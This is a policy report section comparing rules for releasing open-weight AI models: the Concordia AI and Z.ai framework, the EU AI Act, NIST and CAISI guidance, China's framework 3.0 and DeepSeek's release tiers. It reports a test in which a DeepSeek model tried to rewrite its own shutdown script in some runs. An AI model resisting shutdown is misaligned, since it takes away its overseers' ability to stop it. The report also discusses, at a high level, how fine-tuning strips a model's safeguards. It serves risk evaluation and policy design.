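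Outsiders also can't tell from published weights what a developer's filter removed or how the developer tested the result, which is why Casper and colleagues ask for openness about methods and evaluations too. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's training data and code along with its weights, so outsiders can check the data itself instead of relying on a paragraph in a technical report.

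## Frameworks, official standards and law

Developers have disclosed little about their testing, partly because few rules required it. That began to change in 2026, when the European Union gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models, China revised its national safety framework, and two Chinese developers helped write release rules for open weights. Most of these rules still leave the main decision, how much risk is acceptable, to judgement.

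### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed framework for open weights in November 2026. Tse and colleagues adapted it from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's general framework, which often assumes that a developer can still monitor use or withdraw the model. The adapted framework applies only to models near the frontier in some dangerous ability. Its six stages are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

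The thresholds are red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The developer considers four factors to decide where an open-weight model stands relative to these thresholds.

| Factor | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, unmonitored |
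| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | More people can alter the model, maliciously or by accident |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make the harm possible | What counts is the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights |
| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands harm and recovers from it | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses a threshold when its environment, threats and capability together exceed what society can absorb.

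Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, while professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, so the model's developer can't judge the danger from ordinary users by what they could do on their own.

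For these reasons, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They give no formula, but the argument amounts to this:

An open-weight model crosses the threshold if s + g ≥ T − m

Here s is the model's score as released, g is the amount tampering adds to it, T is the threshold for a closed model, and m is an allowance for the developer no longer being able to monitor use or withdraw the model. The framework gives no value for m and no method of choosing one. It also makes it easy to count g twice, because a developer that has tested a fine-tuned version has already included g in the score and should lower the threshold only by m.

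The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that people can no longer steer or shut down a model, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's own testing casts doubt on this. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Those filters don't come with downloaded weights. One experiment on one model is weak evidence, but it's enough to justify including loss of control in the framework.

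### A hypothetical model in the framework

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at hacking. The figures in this example are invented. The model can run its own code by exploiting 5 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws as released, and 9 after malicious fine-tuning. The best open model already available manages 6 as released and 8 after the same fine-tuning.

| Stage | Outcome for the invented model | Basis |
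|---|---|---|
| Identification | The main threat is criminal groups that turn published security fixes into attacks | Judgement, informed by past cases |
| Thresholds | A closed model would need stronger safeguards at 12 flaws, an open one at some lower number | Judgement |
| Analysis | 5 flaws as released and 9 after fine-tuning | Measurement |
| Evaluation | Green if the lower number is 10, yellow if it is 6 | Follows from the threshold |
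| Mitigation | If yellow, hosted access while software maintainers fix flaws | Judgement about how long they need |
| Governance | A committee approves the release, and auditors get the weights beforehand | Depends on who sits on the committee |

Only the analysis stage produces a measurement, and it is imprecise. If the 41 flaws are a random sample of the flaws that matter, a score of 9 has a margin of error of about five flaws, so the range includes both possible thresholds.

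In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The yellow zone is harder because a closed model can be sold with identity checks and filters, but publishing the weights removes those controls. Tse and colleagues list alternatives, such as access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or hosting the model while the review continues. Their example of staged access is GLM-5.3, whose developer co-wrote the framework and whose review left almost no public evidence. More usefully, they recommend that developers retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor, so a developer that tested only new base models would have missed its new abilities.

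Two reviewers could put the invented model in different zones solely because they disagreed about societal resilience. Suppose owners in one country install 60% of security fixes within a month, and owners in another 20%. Criminals who need a month to build an attack would find 40% of machines exposed in the first country and 80% in the second. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach both countries at once. A developer could base its assessment on the least prepared country, an average weighted by the number of machines, or its own country, and each choice gives a different answer.

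Researchers can measure some parts of resilience, such as how quickly people install updates and what share of companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences. Public understanding of misinformation, which the framework also counts, is much harder to put on the same scale. Resilience is a good reason to give defenders early access, but it is a poor basis for calculating a threshold until someone works out how to combine these parts.

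### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act backs its rules with fines and puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

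The threshold is easy to apply. Suppose the invented model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and learned from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is under the threshold. If the company then spends 3 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b gives a training time of 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has had the most thorough published worst-case test of any open-weight model, yet it probably falls below the threshold.

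The Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. A developer qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if it publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A model with systemic risk is not exempt from any of these duties.

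The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its appendix on evaluation lists fine-tuning among the ways to elicit a model's abilities, and says testers should match what misusers could realistically do. For an open-weight model, that should mean malicious fine-tuning. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The duty to guard the weights ends when the developer publishes them. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand.

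According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines gave an indicative test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the invented model, a third is 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $7 million at $3 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, would take one 47,000th of that much computing and cost about $150. The test sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its records, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes safeguards. Those who remove them to cause harm would be unlikely to register with a regulator anyway.

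The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

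The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is a small team to check the claims of every large developer in the world. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect existing copies. The requirement to evaluate before release therefore matters far more for open-weight models than the power to order withdrawal.

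高 reports that an amendment to the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, both well-documented harms of image generators. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It is less clear how it will apply to someone who shares a small adapter file rather than a finished app.

### American guidance and testing

The United States has relied on advice and government testing. In a 2024 report, NTIA recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. It proposed that the government collect evidence about these models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

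That month, NIST issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as NIST AI 800-1. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and release the model only when they can manage that risk. The draft recommends judging marginal risk against existing models and tools, making precautions proportionate to it, and considering that published weights can't be taken back. The recommendations are sound but voluntary, and a company applying them still has to set its own limit on acceptable risk.

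CAISI, which is part of NIST, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The next month, the government's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and told CAISI to evaluate advanced American and Chinese models for national security risks. CAISI can test unreleased models when developers agree, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but it doesn't license releases.

Export controls are the main American measure with legal force. Their use against Anthropic in June 2026 worked only because the company could switch its models off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which do not include a published file that anyone can copy.

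### China's framework and DeepSeek's tiers

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, responded partly to the worldwide spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). According to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), released on September 14, 2026, one weakness of open models is that their safeguards can be removed, and one weakness of closed models is that outsiders can't see or easily audit their rules.

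Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework grades risk by factors such as where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. It also lists prohibited uses for people who download open models. It isn't binding law, but a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a yardstick. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a government research institute describes a system of company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Another official admits in the same article that China still lacks regular professional testing of safeguards and for hidden backdoors in open-source components.

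On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which of its models to release openly. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek puts each model in one of three tiers for each area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face the strictest rules in one area. 程 (2026) gives the tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

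| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, mitigations, testing without filters and committee approval |
| L3 | At least as strong as leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

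DeepSeek's policy combines the relative and absolute rules that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, and its red lines are the absolute limit. DeepSeek also commits to recording each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which should help it notice risk building up over many small steps.

The test without filters is weaker than it sounds. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes it as a test without the safeguards that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. Neither account describes removing the model's trained refusals or fine-tuning it for harm, and these steps could change the tier. As released, the invented model exploits fewer flaws than its open rival (5 against 6), so it is L1. After fine-tuning, it exploits more (9 against 8), so it is L2.

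The other weakness is that DeepSeek makes all the decisions itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, law, models and products. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek has promised to include in each model card the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. It also says its safety evaluation teams are independent of the teams that manage releases.

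### How the rules compare

| Rules | Tests of altered models | Baseline | Numerical threshold | Outside testing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Yes, including fine-tuning | Existing tools and closed models | None | Audits with full access to the weights | Watch for altered versions, and respond through platforms and others |
| EU Act and Code | Implied by the rules on elicitation | Allows comparison with similar models | 10²⁵ operations, a measure of computing | Yes, with exceptions | Report serious incidents |
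| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Advises allowing for fine-tuning by misusers | Existing models and tools | None | Encouraged | Collect and respond to reports of misuse |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Lists removed safeguards as a risk | Not among its main grading factors | None for capability | Third-party verification and spot checks | Prohibited uses for people who download models |
| DeepSeek's policy | Without server filters; no fine-tuning described | Best open-weight and leading closed models | None | Summaries of any outside results | Follow public reports and research |

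None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for dangerous capability. The EU does have a threshold, but it determines which developers must evaluate their models, not whether they may release them. Only the EU can penalize a company for skipping the evaluation. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is more explicit, however, about which altered versions of a model a developer should test.

### Tiers, small developers and missing measurements

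Özcan and colleagues make the best case for common tiers. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing, so the first company's caution adds little safety and loses it customers. Shared rules would reduce the less careful company's advantage, at least among developers who follow them. Tiers also keep most open models out of the review process. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others, so putting them all through the same review makes little sense.

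Small developers still have reason to worry about cost. A $100,000 evaluation adds 0.05% to the cost of a $200 million model but 10% to the cost of a $1 million one. Exempting small companies would leave a gap, because a small company can fine-tune somebody else's large model and release a dangerous model. It would be better to base the exemption on what the model can do, as the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework does, and to have a government laboratory pay for tests that a small developer can't afford.

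A deeper objection is that regulators are writing rules before researchers know how to take the measurements. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, staff of the EU's AI Office and outside researchers largely accept this. EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, but they write that nobody has a clear scientific method for deciding when requiring an evaluation meets that standard. They break the problem into three parts:

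- **Suitability.** The evaluation has to reveal something about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the threat, rigorous, and sensitive enough to show a change in the model's ability.
- **Necessity.** No cheaper or less intrusive evaluation would be equally effective.
- **Balance.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given the risk and the size of the company.

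Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. To test hacking ability, a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the relevant code. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it. If the model succeeds, the regulator would move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which has more tasks and costs more to run.

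Testing in stages could save a lot of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 100 models a year and a regulator has three tests, costing $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million per model. Giving every model all three would cost $111 million. If every model takes the cheapest test, ten go on to the second and two to the third, the total is $4 million. The risk is that the first test misses a dangerous model. If two of the 100 models are dangerous and the test has an independent 10% chance of missing each, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them gets no further testing.

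For an open-weight model, even the first test has to use a version with the refusals removed, because the original could fail by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests.

A suitable test can also become unsuitable quickly. In February 2026, Mougan and colleagues rated CyberGym highly for sensitivity. By August, it no longer distinguished well between the models on GLM-5.3's model card. A law that named CyberGym in February would have been out of date within six months. The EU instead requires up-to-date methods in a code that officials can revise. This approach is better suited to such changes, but it gives developers less certainty about what will satisfy the regulator.

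Waiting for mature measurements also has a drawback, because developers keep publishing weights in the meantime. Even without an agreed limit, a regulator could require every developer near the frontier to test a fine-tuned version of its model, run the same tests on the best open model available, and publish both sets of scores with their margins of error before release. This would not settle whether the invented model, with 9 flaws against its rival's 8, is safe to publish, but outsiders would have both numbers while the developer could still change its mind.
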